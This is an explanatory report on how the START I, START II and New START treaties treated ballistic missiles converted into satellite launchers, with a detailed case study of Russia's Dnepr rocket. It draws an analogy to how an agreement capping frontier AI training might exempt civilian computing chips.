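# Space launchers made from ballistic missiles under START I and New START, and what they suggest for exempting civilian AI computing power

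## Why does an arms treaty have to deal with space rockets?

A space-launch vehicle is a rocket that carries objects into orbit or the upper atmosphere. Many such rockets began as weapons. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States developed its launchers alongside its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach another continent. Boulware (2018), an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the U.S. government, traces the American launchers Atlas, Delta and Titan to missiles. The Soviet Union did much the same. It launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified R-7, the first ICBM.

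So when the two countries agreed to cut their long-range missiles, they had to decide what would happen to missiles that somebody wanted to use for launching satellites. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, and New START, the treaty of 2010, limited ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) but let both countries use such missiles to launch satellites under certain conditions. Governments that wanted to cap the training of the most powerful AI systems without restricting civilian computing would face a comparable problem.

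### How a missile and a launcher share hardware

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight. Once the payload has the right speed and direction, it separates and coasts to the target along an arc that lies mostly above the atmosphere. The rocket consists of several stacked sections, or stages. The first stage is the lowest and largest, and it lifts everything off the ground. When its propellant runs out, explosive bolts or a cutting charge detach it and the next stage ignites.

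The reason for stages is arithmetic. Leaving gravity and air drag aside, a rocket that weighs $m_0$ at ignition and $m_1$ when its propellant is gone gains a speed of

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln(m_0/m_1)$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, roughly 2.8 kilometres per second for solid propellant. A warhead bound for a target 10,000 kilometres away needs at least about 7.2 kilometres per second. A single stage would reach that speed only by shrinking to one-thirteenth of its starting weight, and the casing, nozzle, guidance system and warhead would all have to fit within that thirteenth. With three stages that add 2.4 kilometres per second each, every stage has to burn away a little under three-fifths of the weight it is pushing, and its empty casing drops off before the next one lights.

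A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, only about 8 percent faster than the warhead in this example. So a rocket that can send a heavy warhead to another continent can usually put a lighter object into orbit, sometimes with an extra stage.

Ballistic missiles and space launchers differ mostly near the top. *Long Range Missiles*, a primer from the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons proliferation, says that the same engine can serve in either and that the main difference is the payload. Engineers prefer solid fuel for missiles, because it keeps for years and allows a quick launch, and liquid fuel for launchers, but this is only a preference. A warhead comes back through the atmosphere at up to twenty times the speed of sound, so it travels in a reentry vehicle, a cone with a heat shield that also holds the gear for arming and detonating it. A satellite stays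 up, so it doesn't need a reentry vehicle. It does need a final sideways push, because an object stays in orbit only if it is moving fast enough and roughly parallel to the ground when the engines stop. Engineers often add a small upper stage to provide this push.

Engineers also change the path programmed into the guidance system so that the rocket reaches orbit instead of a target. Onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the rocket's motion, and a flight computer compares it with that path and corrects the steering.

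A country with a space launcher has already solved many of the technical problems of building a long-range missile. *Space Power Interests* (Hayes 1997) includes a table of the ways a country could acquire such missiles. A country that builds its own from scratch has to master guidance, control, propulsion, structures and materials, and it needs scientists, laboratories and test sites. For a country that starts from a space launcher, the only technical entries are the reentry vehicle, heat shields, and tracking and control. Hayes was considering countries new to long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had already designed and tested reentry vehicles for their missiles, so their list was even shorter.

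START I therefore classified missiles by type. Once a party had tested or deployed a ballistic missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle, whatever it carried.

### The three treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991. The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to take on the Soviet obligations under it. The treaty expired in December 2009, according to *Historic Background*, a U.S. Army information paper on its effects on Army programmes.

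Article II of the *START Treaty*, as published by the U.S. State Department, limits each side to 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers combined) and 6,000 warheads on them, to be reached within seven years of entry into force. The parties calculated missile warheads by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by a fixed number of warheads attributed to that type, such as ten for the SS-18, the Soviet heavy ICBM. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 2,246 delivery vehicles and 10,563 warheads in September 1990, and the Soviet Union had 2,500 and 10,271, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the U.S. government's commentary on START I. Each side therefore had to cut its counted warheads by more than 40% and its delivery vehicles by around a third.

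START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, never entered into force. Its main aim was to rid both sides of ICBMs with more than one warhead by 2003. Even there the negotiators kept room for satellites. The text of START II, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of 1993, contains an exception for launchers of multiple-warhead ICBMs at space launch facilities, except launchers of heavy ICBMs. (A launcher, in treaty language, is the silo, vehicle, submarine tube or pad from which a missile flies. The rocket itself is not the launcher.)

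New START followed in 2010 and entered into force on 5 February 2011. It lowered the ceilings to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. For deployed missiles, the parties also counted the reentry vehicles actually on board instead of using the attributed numbers, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. They extended the treaty once, in 2021, by the five years its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) covers these events and the older agreements.

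### Why both sides wanted to keep the option

A treaty that lowers the number of deployed missiles leaves its parties with many undeployed ones. Under START I, a party could get below its ceiling by eliminating silos and submarine tubes, and keep most of the missiles that had been in them. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the only provision that forced anyone to destroy a ballistic missile was a cap of 250 on spare mobile ICBMs, which travel by road or rail. The owner could pay to scrap or store the rest, or find a use for them.

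The United States built up a large stock of surplus missile motors. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which does research for the federal government, counts several hundred solid-fuelled ICBMs retired over the decades, each with three or more rocket motors. Arms control was one reason for the retirements, along with old technology and changes in force planning. The motors last so long that substantial numbers are still stored at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. According to Boulware, one Air Force centre held 186 booster systems from the Peacekeeper missile and 537 from the Minuteman II in 2018. A booster system is a stage's motor and casing together with its propellant and controls. The Army saw surplus motors as a cheap way to launch payloads in missile-defence work and as attractive for space launches.

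The two countries differed on selling launches to commercial customers, which the United States mostly ruled out for its own missiles. The policy dates from 1994, and Congress wrote it into law in 1998. Under the statute, a federal agency may convert an excess ICBM into a space vehicle only if this saves the government money compared with buying a commercial launch, meets the mission's requirements, respects international obligations and has the approval of the Secretary of Defense. Part of the reason, according to GAO (2017), the auditor that works for Congress, is that cheap surplus motors on the commercial market could discourage innovation by American launch companies. Opponents of commercial reuse had complained for years that government-supplied rockets kept new firms out. These concerns were unrelated to nuclear weapons, and the restrictions meant that the American interest in the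 treaty permission lay in launching the government's own payloads more cheaply.

Russia sold launches on converted missiles to foreign customers, but it is harder to document how far the hope of revenue drove particular decisions. After reports that Russia would launch satellites from an active missile base, a reader commented on the website post *Dombarovsky and START I* (2005) that using up some of the newer missiles this way made no sense, except for the "short sighted aim of gaining revenue". The post's writer did not rule out that aim. Both were outsiders guessing, but the guess fits a country with many ageing missiles and little money.

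Habit also mattered, because by 1991 both countries had been launching satellites on rockets derived from missiles for more than thirty years. A flat ban on using ICBMs and SLBMs for this purpose would have conflicted with how their space programmes had developed. According to the American commentary, both parties recognised such launches as "valid and economical". The Soviet side may have described its view differently, though it signed the same text.

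### Why each side worried about the other's launches

The same commentary then notes that a missile set aside for launching satellites could still be used as a weapon. This danger is called breakout, a fast move from permitted holdings to a forbidden capability. Suppose a party kept fifty SS-18s (an invented number) outside the central limits as space launchers, then put reentry vehicles back on them. At ten warheads each, they would add 500 warheads, more than 8 percent on top of the 6,000 ceiling. Without a rule, nothing would have limited the number, since an owner could have called any surplus missile a space launcher.

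A missile in a warehouse is not a threat until its owner has a launcher for it, so the negotiators spent a lot of effort on launchers. Space launch sites were sensitive because they had both working launchers and rockets. Spare missiles near ordinary silos raised a related fear, that crews would use them to reload the silos after firing. START I therefore regulated where space launches could take place and how many missiles could be kept there, as well as what the rockets could carry.

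The second worry was about tests. A country can't rely on a long-range missile without flying it repeatedly to see where it lands, and other countries watch each flight. START I also made the parties share telemetry, the measurements that a rocket radios to the ground during flight, with only limited exceptions. One exception was for space launches. According to the Army's paper, the signals from a satellite payload did not have to be readable, but those from the missile stages below did. A party might then call a flight a space launch, put a new reentry vehicle on top and learn from it in private. The ban on flying missiles with reentry vehicles from space launch sites prevented this. According to the American commentary, the ban was meant to stop a party from evading the rules on sharing test data to develop "forbidden military capabilities", while retired missiles could still be used for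 commerce and science.

The fear about tests seems the more practical of the two. A disguised test needs only one flight, while turning a stock of launchers back into weapons would take many missiles, many reentry vehicles and enough places to fire from, and the other side might see some of the work.

### The same question for AI chips

Computing power, often shortened to compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that AI chips perform, or can perform in a given time. AI developers use it mainly for training and inference. Training runs enormous quantities of data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine what the model produces, step by step. Inference runs the finished model for its users, for example to answer a question or translate a page. Frontier training is training at the scale of the most capable current models, which uses very large numbers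 of linked chips for weeks or months.

Many of the chips that can train frontier AI models also handle inference, scientific simulation and smaller training runs, and operators can, to a considerable extent, switch them between jobs by loading different software. If governments agreed to cap frontier training and counted every such chip, they would also cap a great deal of ordinary computing that nobody meant to restrict. If they counted only the chips training a frontier model at the moment, a company or state could build up any quantity of the others and switch them over later. Proposals for such agreements differ on which chips to count, but the drafters always have to say what exempts a chip: its owner, its location, the job it is running, or a hardware feature that makes it slow or expensive to convert to training.

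## What did START I allow space launches to do?

START I, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, covers space launches in a few paragraphs of Articles III, IV, V and X, none of which explicitly permits them. Article IV(4) sets limits for ICBMs and SLBMs "used for delivering objects into the upper atmosphere or space", which implies that both countries would use missiles this way. An annex of 38 agreed statements, as binding as the articles, adds several more rules.

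Under START I, a ballistic missile used to launch satellites was still legally a missile. The treaty has procedures for converting a heavy bomber into, for example, a tanker aircraft, which then fell under looser limits. It has no procedure for converting a ballistic missile, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. To launch a satellite, a party moved an ICBM or SLBM to a declared site and fired it. Until launch, the missile was classed as "non-deployed", like a spare in a warehouse.

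A rocket at a space launch site did not count toward START I's main ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. Those ceilings covered only deployed weapons, and the treaty's definition of a deployed launcher excluded any silo or mobile launcher at a space launch facility. An SS-18 in a silo at its home base would count as one delivery vehicle and ten warheads, but in a silo at a launch site it would not count toward either ceiling. Smaller limits still applied. For instance, a mobile launcher at a launch site counted toward the limit of 110 undeployed mobile launchers in Article IV(2)(a).

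### Where launches could take place

Article IV(4)(a) allowed each party up to five space launch facilities, defined as "specified" sites from which a party used ICBMs or SLBMs to send objects into the upper atmosphere or space. A site was "specified" only if the party listed it in the treaty's database, the Memorandum of Understanding. Parties had to list their missile bases but could choose whether to list a launch site. They had a reason to do so because Article IV(9)(a) allowed undeployed missiles only at certain places, including space launch facilities, storage and repair facilities, and test ranges. An undeployed missile anywhere else was a violation unless it was in transit, and Article IV(12) limited each transit to 30 days.

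Article IV(4)(b) limited each party to 20 launchers across all its launch sites, of which at most ten could be silos or mobile launchers of ICBMs. The rest had to be soft-site launchers, which are fixed land pads without silos. The limit on silos and mobile launchers was probably lower because a silo protects its missile and a mobile launcher can hide, so both would be more useful in a war than an open pad. Article V(9) confined soft-site launchers to test ranges and space launch facilities, and gave the parties 60 days to eliminate any others. The Twenty-seventh Agreed Statement exempted six disused pads at Cape Canaveral from this rule, but the United States would have had to declare a site around them before using one for an ICBM or SLBM. Article III(9)(d) tied each silo to a single type of missile but, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, exempted pads, so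 a space programme could launch several types from one pad.

Under Article IV(4)(c), a launch site could not hold more missiles than it had launchers. This addressed the fear of reloading, because a site could not keep spare missiles. The caps of five sites and 20 launchers applied "unless otherwise agreed", so the parties could raise them without amending the treaty, but the rule on missiles per launcher had no such clause.

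Two provisions kept space launch facilities away from the missile force. Article IV(4)(a) forbade them to overlap an ICBM base, and Article IV(11)(c) required them to be at least 100 kilometres from any silo base, rail-mobile base or deployment area. Road-mobile missiles made their routine movements within deployment areas, each of which could cover 125,000 square kilometres, so the buffer ruled out a lot of territory.

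Russia's plan to launch satellites from the active SS-18 base at Dombarovsky in 2005 raised problems under both provisions. *Dombarovsky and START I* noted that a space launch facility could be as small as a single silo, so a generous reading of "overlap" might have allowed one at the edge of the base. The 100-kilometre provision was harder to satisfy, since the whole area measured only about 150 by 130 kilometres. The only solution the paper identified was for Russia not to declare the silo as a space launch facility and to keep counting it under the ICBM limit. That reading fits the definition, which covers only sites that a party has specified, but an undeclared silo at a base remains a deployed launcher and counts towards the limit of 1,600. Joint Statement 21, which the parties later agreed in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's body for such questions, also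 concerns Article IV(4).

A party could turn part of an old missile base into a space launch facility by following the steps in the Twenty-sixth Agreed Statement. First it had to remove all strategic arms and support equipment from the base. Then it had to eliminate every silo outside the portion it wanted to keep. The other side inspected the base to confirm that the work was complete, and only then could the owner declare the remaining portion a space launch facility. The missile base could never reopen. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the limit of ten silos and mobile launchers and the 100-kilometre distance still applied to the new site.

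The statement has a special provision for the SS-18. START I obliged the Soviet Union to destroy 154 of its 308 SS-18 silos, and it could not keep any of those 154 for launching satellites. It could use silos from the other 154 for that purpose only if it eliminated all the remaining SS-18 silos at the same base. These strict conditions meant that a party could not keep silos it had to eliminate by relabelling them.

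One gap in these arrangements was that space launch facilities were not open to inspection. Each side had the right to inspect eliminated facilities, so when the negotiators wrote the rules for old bases, they exempted the launch portion from those inspections. The other side could confirm on site that the rest of a base had been eliminated, but for the launch silos it relied on satellite photographs and other remote observation, notifications, and the signals from each flight.

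Launches from ships and aircraft using converted ICBMs needed a separate agreement. Article V(18) banned long-range ballistic missiles on surface vessels and ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, and these bans covered satellite launchers made from ICBMs. Under the Thirtieth Agreed Statement, the parties could permit such launches through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission without formally amending the treaty.

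### What the rocket could carry

Article V(14) forbids using space launch facilities to flight-test any ICBM or SLBM equipped with reentry vehicles. A reentry vehicle is defined as an object that can survive the fall through the dense atmosphere and is meant to deliver a weapon to a target or to test such a delivery. The weapon need not be nuclear. According to the commentary on the definitions at FAS, the American negotiators insisted on this because otherwise a party could have put conventional explosives on an ICBM and claimed that the missile fell outside the limits.

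A capsule that returned a scientific experiment from orbit would survive reentry, but it would seem to fall outside the ban under the second half of the definition, because it wasn't designed to deliver a weapon or test the delivery of one. It might not look very different from a vehicle that was designed for those purposes on a foreign radar.

The ban depended on the launch site, so both countries could still test missiles with reentry vehicles, but only from declared test ranges. Article IV(1)(d) separately capped the missiles at those ranges at a total of 35 during the first seven years and 25 afterwards.

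Article V(15) prohibits using ICBMs and SLBMs to deliver objects into space "for purposes inconsistent with existing international obligations". It doesn't list those obligations, but the obvious one is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Article V(18)(c) of START I separately bans systems for putting weapons of mass destruction into full or partial orbit, so Article V(15) mostly closed off other kinds of misuse.

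None of these provisions requires a civilian payload. Under the treaty's text, a party could launch a military communications satellite on a retired ICBM as freely as a weather satellite. The negotiators excluded a piece of hardware and left the rest to international law, without trying to tell good satellites from bad ones.

The First Agreed Statement also forbade the parties to transfer strategic arms covered by the treaty to other countries, so a foreign customer could buy a launch but could not take possession of the rocket. The ban exempted arrangements that existed at signature, and the only one was the American supply of Trident missiles to Britain.

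### How a rocket stayed accountable

Relabelling a missile could not remove it from START I, because Article III(9)(b) classified missiles by type, regardless of how an individual missile would be used. If one missile had been tested as a weapon, all missiles of that type counted as weapons.

Under Article III(3)(a), if a country maintained, stored and moved a type of missile in stages, the first stage counted as a whole missile. A Minuteman first stage stored by itself therefore counted as a Minuteman, while second and third stages did not count. This rule covered all American ICBMs and SLBMs.

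The Soviet Union kept all its ICBMs except the SS-13, which came in stages, assembled in launch canisters, the sealed tubes used to transport and launch them. For these missiles, the treaty counted the assembled missile in its canister as the unit. Under Article III(3)(d), a canister was treated as containing a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. Soviet negotiators had insisted throughout the talks that canister and missile were inseparable. For a satellite launch, counting by stage or by canister gave the same result, because the rocket counted until it flew.

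The Twenty-eighth Agreed Statement closes a loophole created by this difference. If a party kept a type of missile assembled, so that the whole missile was the unit counted, it could have taken some apart and stored the first stages somewhere else, where they would not have counted. The statement lists the few places where a first stage of such a missile may be separate from the rest: production plants, sites for test firings, elimination facilities and exhibitions. If one turned up anywhere else, every missile of that type would from then on fall under the first-stage rule, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

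A party might also have tried to redesign a missile until it counted as a new type. According to the commentary on the treaty's definitions, a new type has to differ from every earlier one in at least one respect, such as having a different number of stages, a different kind of propellant, a 10 percent change in launch weight or a 5 percent change in first-stage diameter. The intent was to require substantial engineering and flight-testing. Even a new type would still have been an ICBM, with limits of its own.

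A satellite launcher made by adding an upper stage to a missile has a different number of stages from that missile, so under the thresholds alone it might no longer have counted as the old type. One American rocket was exempted this way. The Strategic Target System, or STARS, combined the first two stages of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile already out of service, with a new third stage. The Twenty-ninth Agreed Statement records that STARS is not a Polaris A-3, so no START provision applied to it. But the parties had to write this down for one named rocket, which they treated as a research booster under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For a type still in service, the first-stage rule had the opposite effect, because the first stage still counted as a missile of its old type whatever engineers put on top.

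Rockets that were not derived from weapons did not raise this problem. In January 1991 the United States told the Soviet negotiators that Pegasus, an air-launched rocket with newly designed and manufactured stages, was neither a weapon-delivery vehicle nor a ballistic missile, and the Soviet side agreed. The Nineteenth Agreed Statement covers a harder case, mobile launchers built only for space rockets, which neither country had. It allows them if remote observation can distinguish them from missile launchers, they never contain an ICBM or SLBM, and they stay away from mobile missile bases. A party also may not produce or store more of them than its space launches require. This last condition is unusual in START I because it ties a quantity to a need. The commentary at FAS does not explain how to measure that need, though a party that doubted the other's figures could raise a compliance concern.

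### Missiles that had left service

The rules were looser for missiles that neither side deployed any more. START I called a missile type "retired" if it was in service when the treaty took effect but later left service, and "former" if it had left service before then. The Thirty-seventh Agreed Statement exempted most missiles in both groups from the restrictions on location and the rule of one missile per launcher at a launch site. Article V(10)(a) allowed them to be launched only from designated test launchers or space launch facilities.

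The treaty gave mobile types much less relief, even after retirement. It classified the Peacekeeper as mobile, although the United States had only ever deployed it in silos. Retired mobile types that had ever had more than one warhead stayed subject to the cap of 250 spare mobile missiles, and the Peacekeeper carried ten warheads. The launchers of retired and former types remained subject to all the limits, except for one Minuteman I test launcher in California.

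START I restricted the oldest missiles least. The Soviet SS-9 and the American Titan II fitted the definition of a former type, but the negotiators left both off the treaty's list because the parties planned to use them only for space launches. In effect, none of the treaty applied to them as long as nobody tested them with reentry vehicles. One such test would make the missile a new type of ICBM. In April 1990 the United States had told the Soviet side that it had eliminated every Titan II launcher except one in Arizona, which was a museum exhibit and could not launch anything.

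The table shows which of the limits on undeployed missiles applied to each group.

| Missile type | Example | No more missiles than launchers at a launch site, IV(4)(c) | Cap of 250 spare mobile missiles, IV(1)(a) | Declared locations only, IV(9)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo or submarine type in service | SS-18, SS-19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mobile type in service | SS-25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retired silo or submarine type | Poseidon, once retired | No | No | No |
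| Retired mobile type that ever had several warheads | Peacekeeper, once retired | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retired mobile type with one warhead | SS-25, once retired | Yes | No | Yes |
| Older missile left off the treaty's lists | SS-9, Titan II | No | No | No |

The pattern is fairly sensible. START I lifted its limits as a missile became harder to use as a weapon, and kept them longest on mobile missiles, which a party could most easily hide.

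### Notice and telemetry

START I defined a "flight test" as any launch of a missile and everything that follows, over any distance and from any place. A satellite launch on an ICBM was therefore a flight test even if it wasn't meant to test the missile, so the treaty's rules on notification and flight signals applied to space launches without needing separate provisions.

Article VIII(3) required notice of movements as well as flight tests, so if a missile was of a type in service, the other side would learn both that it was travelling to a launch site and that it was about to fly. These notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a permanent communication link between the two governments, and the receiving side had an hour to acknowledge each one.

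The two countries had agreed in May 1988 to notify each other of ICBM and SLBM launches, and START I preserved this agreement even in a crisis. Article XIV lets a party disperse its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers when it fears for their survival. During a dispersal, it may suspend inspections and all notifications except those of flight tests under the 1988 agreement. Without notice, a space launch could be mistaken for an attack, because a rocket rising from a former missile silo looks the same to an early-warning system whether it carries a satellite or a warhead.

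Under Article X, which governs telemetry, a party must take measurements on board during every flight test and broadcast all of them. It may not encrypt or jam the signals, send them in a narrow beam that others can't receive, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. Afterwards it must give the other side tapes of everything the missile broadcast and the data needed to interpret them. A general exception in Article X(6) allows up to eleven flights a year with concealed data.

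This was a problem for satellite owners, because a communications satellite with encrypted signals would break the rule by switching on. The Thirty-first Agreed Statement therefore exempted an object launched on an ICBM or SLBM from the telemetry rules once it was in orbit or had reached escape velocity, the speed at which it leaves the Earth for good. Until then, the payload fell under the same rules as the rocket stages beneath it. According to the Army's summary of the treaty, payload signals did not have to be readable, but the summary omits this timing condition.

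Under the wording, a payload on a short research flight into the upper atmosphere never qualified, because it never reached orbit. That seems right for the purpose, since a short flight up and back resembles a missile's path and is where a party would have had most to gain from hiding measurements.

### How many weapons could the launch sites have added?

The limits allow a rough estimate of the worst case. Suppose a party filled all 20 launchers at its space launch facilities and put ten reentry vehicles on each missile, the most that Article V(12)(a) allows on any ICBM or SLBM. Against the main ceilings, that gives

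$$\frac{20}{1600} = 1.25\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20 \times 10}{6000} \approx 3.3\%$$

So a party that broke the ban on reentry vehicles at all 20 launchers at once would have gained up to 200 warheads on top of 6,000. The true figure would probably have been lower, because few missile types could carry ten warheads and at least half of the launchers had to be open pads, which offer no protection. The silos and mobile launchers, ten at most, would have carried no more than 100 warheads, or 1.7 percent of the 6,000. An increase of this size would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each, and it would have taken some work at sites that the other side was watching from space.

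But the estimate covers only what the launch sites could fire at one time, not the missiles in storage. START I capped stored missiles of mobile types at 250 but set no overall cap for silo-based types. Those had only local limits, such as two or four spares of each type at a silo base under Article IV(1)(c). The treaty also did not cap stored reentry vehicles, because a "warhead" in START I is a unit of account for deployed weapons, not a physical object.

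Suppose again that a party had set aside fifty SS-18s for space launches and kept them all in declared storage. With ten silos at its launch sites, it could have fired ten missiles at first, and the other forty would have had to wait for those silos. Article V(16) banned any system for reloading a silo in less than 12 hours. If the party had no such system, it would have needed at least two days to fire all fifty, and the other side would probably have attacked the silos before then. Ordinary silos would not have helped either, because they already held missiles, and Article IV(11)(a) required storage facilities to be at least 100 kilometres from any base that used the same type.

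The protection therefore came from the scarcity of launchers. A silo is large, slow to build and visible from space, unlike a missile in a shed. If stored missiles could have been fired from their sheds, the cap of 20 launchers would have limited very little.

START II exempted space launch sites more narrowly than START I did. Article II of Archivio Disarmo's *START II* (1993), a copy of the treaty text, covers even test and training launchers of multiple-warhead ICBMs but exempts launchers at space launch facilities, unless they are for heavy ICBMs. START I defines a heavy ICBM as one that weighs more than 106,000 kilograms at launch or can deliver more than 4,350 kilograms, and both limits come from the declared figures for the SS-19. Russia could therefore have kept SS-19 silos at a launch site, but not silos for the larger SS-18. START II never entered into force, so it never required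 Russia to give up its SS-18 launch silos.

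## Which missiles became space launchers, and what changed in them?

Russian organisations have sent satellites towards orbit on five types of Soviet missile. The United States has done the same with old Titan IIs and, since 2000, with motors from two retired missiles, Minuteman II and Peacekeeper. The table covers the Russian launchers. Rokot's total includes two test flights that were not meant to reach orbit, and Volna's excludes its short research flights.

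| Launcher | Missile | Main new parts | Payload to low orbit | Flights | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dnepr | SS-18 | Satellite adapter, flight software | 3.7 tonnes | 1999–2015 | 22 | 1 |
| Rokot | SS-19 | Upper stage | 1.95 tonnes | 1990–2019 | 34 | 2, and 1 partial |
| Strela | SS-19 | Satellite section, flight software | about 1.5 tonnes | 2003–2014 | 3 | 0 |
| Start and Start-1 | SS-25 | One or two extra stages | about 0.5 tonnes | 1993–2006 | 7 | 1 |
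| Shtil | SS-N-23, from submarines | Satellite mounting | roughly 0.1 tonnes | 1998–2006 | 2 | 0 |
| Volna | SS-N-18, from submarines | Small extra motor | roughly 0.1 tonnes | 2005 | 1 | 1 |

Dnepr shows how little a missile had to change, and its operator described the process in a handbook for satellite owners.

### Dnepr: the missile and its new parts

In 1997 the space agencies of Russia and Ukraine founded the International Space Company Kosmotras, which sold launches on SS-18s that were leaving service. ISC Kosmotras' *Dnepr SLS User's Guide* (2001) describes how the work was divided. Russia's defence ministry supplied and stored the missiles and carried out the standard launch operations. The Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, which had designed the missile, also designed the launcher, and the Yuzhmash factory in the same city did the manufacturing. A company in Kharkiv,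 Ukraine, was responsible for the control system. Kazakhstan, where the Baikonur launch site lies, had members on Kosmotras' board. Thiokol, an American maker of rocket motors, helped with the marketing, according to the European Space Agency's *Dnepr Launch Vehicle* (2004).

The first and second stages were standard, unmodified SS-18 stages. In the third stage, engineers altered only the control system, so that it could fly a path into orbit and exchange electrical signals with the satellite. They reused the missile's nose cover. The main new part was an adapter, a conical frame about half a metre high that held the satellite above the third stage. One of the two versions on offer also had a new cylindrical section under the nose cover.

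After the missile's two big stages dropped away, its third stage released the warheads one at a time on separate paths. The third stage's motor towed the load instead of pushing it, so the exhaust flowed past the load. Kosmotras therefore protected the satellites with a shield or a closed container. At release, the motor throttled back from 1.9 to 0.8 tonnes of thrust and the stage drew away from the satellite, which needed no springs to push it free. Because the stage could release ten warheads, it was well suited to releasing many small satellites, and in November 2013 one Dnepr released 32 of them.

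The rocket equation from the first section shows how much of the work the unaltered stages did. With a two-tonne satellite on top, the rocket weighed 208.9 tonnes when its first stage lit, 47.4 tonnes when the second did and 6.3 tonnes when the third did. The stages burned 147.9, 36.7 and 1.9 tonnes of propellant, and their exhaust speeds in a vacuum were about 3.1, 3.3 and 3.0 kilometres per second. Leaving out gravity and air drag, the gains in speed are

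$$3.12\ln\frac{208.9}{61.0} + 3.3\ln\frac{47.4}{10.6} + 3.03\ln\frac{6.27}{4.36} \approx 3.8 + 4.9 + 1.1 = 9.8 \text{ km/s}$$

Gravity and drag reduce the rocket's speed by about 2 kilometres per second, leaving roughly the 7.8 needed for low orbit. So the two stages that Kosmotras did not change supplied almost nine-tenths of the speed.

None of these changes looks hard to undo. To turn a Dnepr back into a weapon, its owner would have had to remove the adapter, load the old flight program and fit reentry vehicles. Russia still had crews maintaining SS-18s in service. START I's rule of classifying missiles by type suits this hardware, because a Dnepr waiting for launch was essentially an SS-18 without warheads.

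### How a stored missile reached orbit

While the SS-18 was in service, crews regularly inspected the missiles and replaced faulty units. Yuzhnoye and institutes of the defence ministry and the space agency also assessed the reliability of the whole type every year. By October 2001 the SS-18 had flown 159 times, with malfunctions on four flights, which Kosmotras attributed to isolated manufacturing defects. The company advertised a reliability of 0.97, which matches the 155 successful flights (97.5 percent).

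That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because many of those flights took place when the missiles were new. The eight launches between 1990 and 2000, two of them Dneprs, are more relevant, and all of them succeeded. But eight launches are too few to show much about reliability, since a missile that failed 31 percent of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty.

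At Baikonur, crews lowered the sealed canister holding the first two stages into a silo. They fitted the third stage with a telemetry system, filled it with propellant and joined it to the rocket inside the silo. After testing the electrical links with a stand-in for the satellite section, they fuelled the two large stages. The work took about 21 days. The fuelled rocket could then stay in the silo for the rest of its service life, as it would have as a weapon.

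The satellite arrived separately, at least 20 days before launch, and technicians assembled it with the adapter and nose cover in a clean room. A special truck drove the nose section to the silo and placed it on the rocket, which took up to three hours. The launch followed within six days. Crews opened the silo door an hour and a half before launch, and the customer could stop the countdown until its last three minutes.

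A black-powder charge filled the canister with gas that threw the rocket out of its silo to a height of about 20 metres before the first stage ignited. According to FAS's *R-36M / SS-18 SATAN*, the missile left its 39-metre-deep silo in the same way.

Dnepr failed once in 22 launches, a success rate of about 95 percent, which is close to the advertised figure. The failure came in July 2006, with a missile more than twenty years old. The hydraulic drive of one of the first stage's four combustion chambers malfunctioned, and the rocket began to roll and lost thrust 74 seconds after lift-off. It crashed about 150 kilometres away in an empty part of Kazakhstan, where its toxic propellant polluted the ground, and Russia paid 1.1 million dollars in compensation.

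### How many SS-18s were available, and how many flew

Kosmotras wrote in 2001 that about 150 missiles were available. In 2004 ESA wrote that over 115 were suitable for conversion, with four silos at Baikonur. Dnepr flew only twice between the two dates, so launches explain very little of the gap. Scrapping may explain most of it, since Russia was scrapping SS-18s at the time and one of the firms in the Dnepr programme coordinated that work. The two organisations may also have counted different things.

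The company planned for far more launches than it sold. According to its handbook, one to three silos and a single shift of workers could support up to 25 launches a year, which would have used up 150 missiles in six years. Dnepr never flew more than three times in a year. It made 22 flights between April 1999 and March 2015, 12 from Baikonur and ten from Yasny, at the Dombarovsky missile base in southern Russia. START I's siting rules caused difficulties at Yasny. At that rate of flights, using all 150 missiles would have taken more than a century, and the missiles would have become unusable before then.

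High prices do not obviously explain the lack of demand. GAO's *Surplus Missile Motors* (2017) lists a Dnepr launch at 29 million dollars, or about 9,100 dollars per kilogram of payload at full capacity. Europe's Vega cost about 18,800 dollars per kilogram, and Rokot between 19,400 and 23,000. Dnepr was cheap partly because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missile.

But few customers had three tonnes to launch. The first flight carried one British satellite of about 350 kilograms. In June 2004, eight payloads for several customers shared a rocket. RussianSpaceWeb's *Dnepr conducts its fourth mission* (2004) lists among them a French research satellite of 125 to 135 kilograms and two Saudi communications satellites of 12 to 20 kilograms each. A low price per kilogram helps a small satellite only if the operator can find enough other satellites going to the same orbit in the same month.

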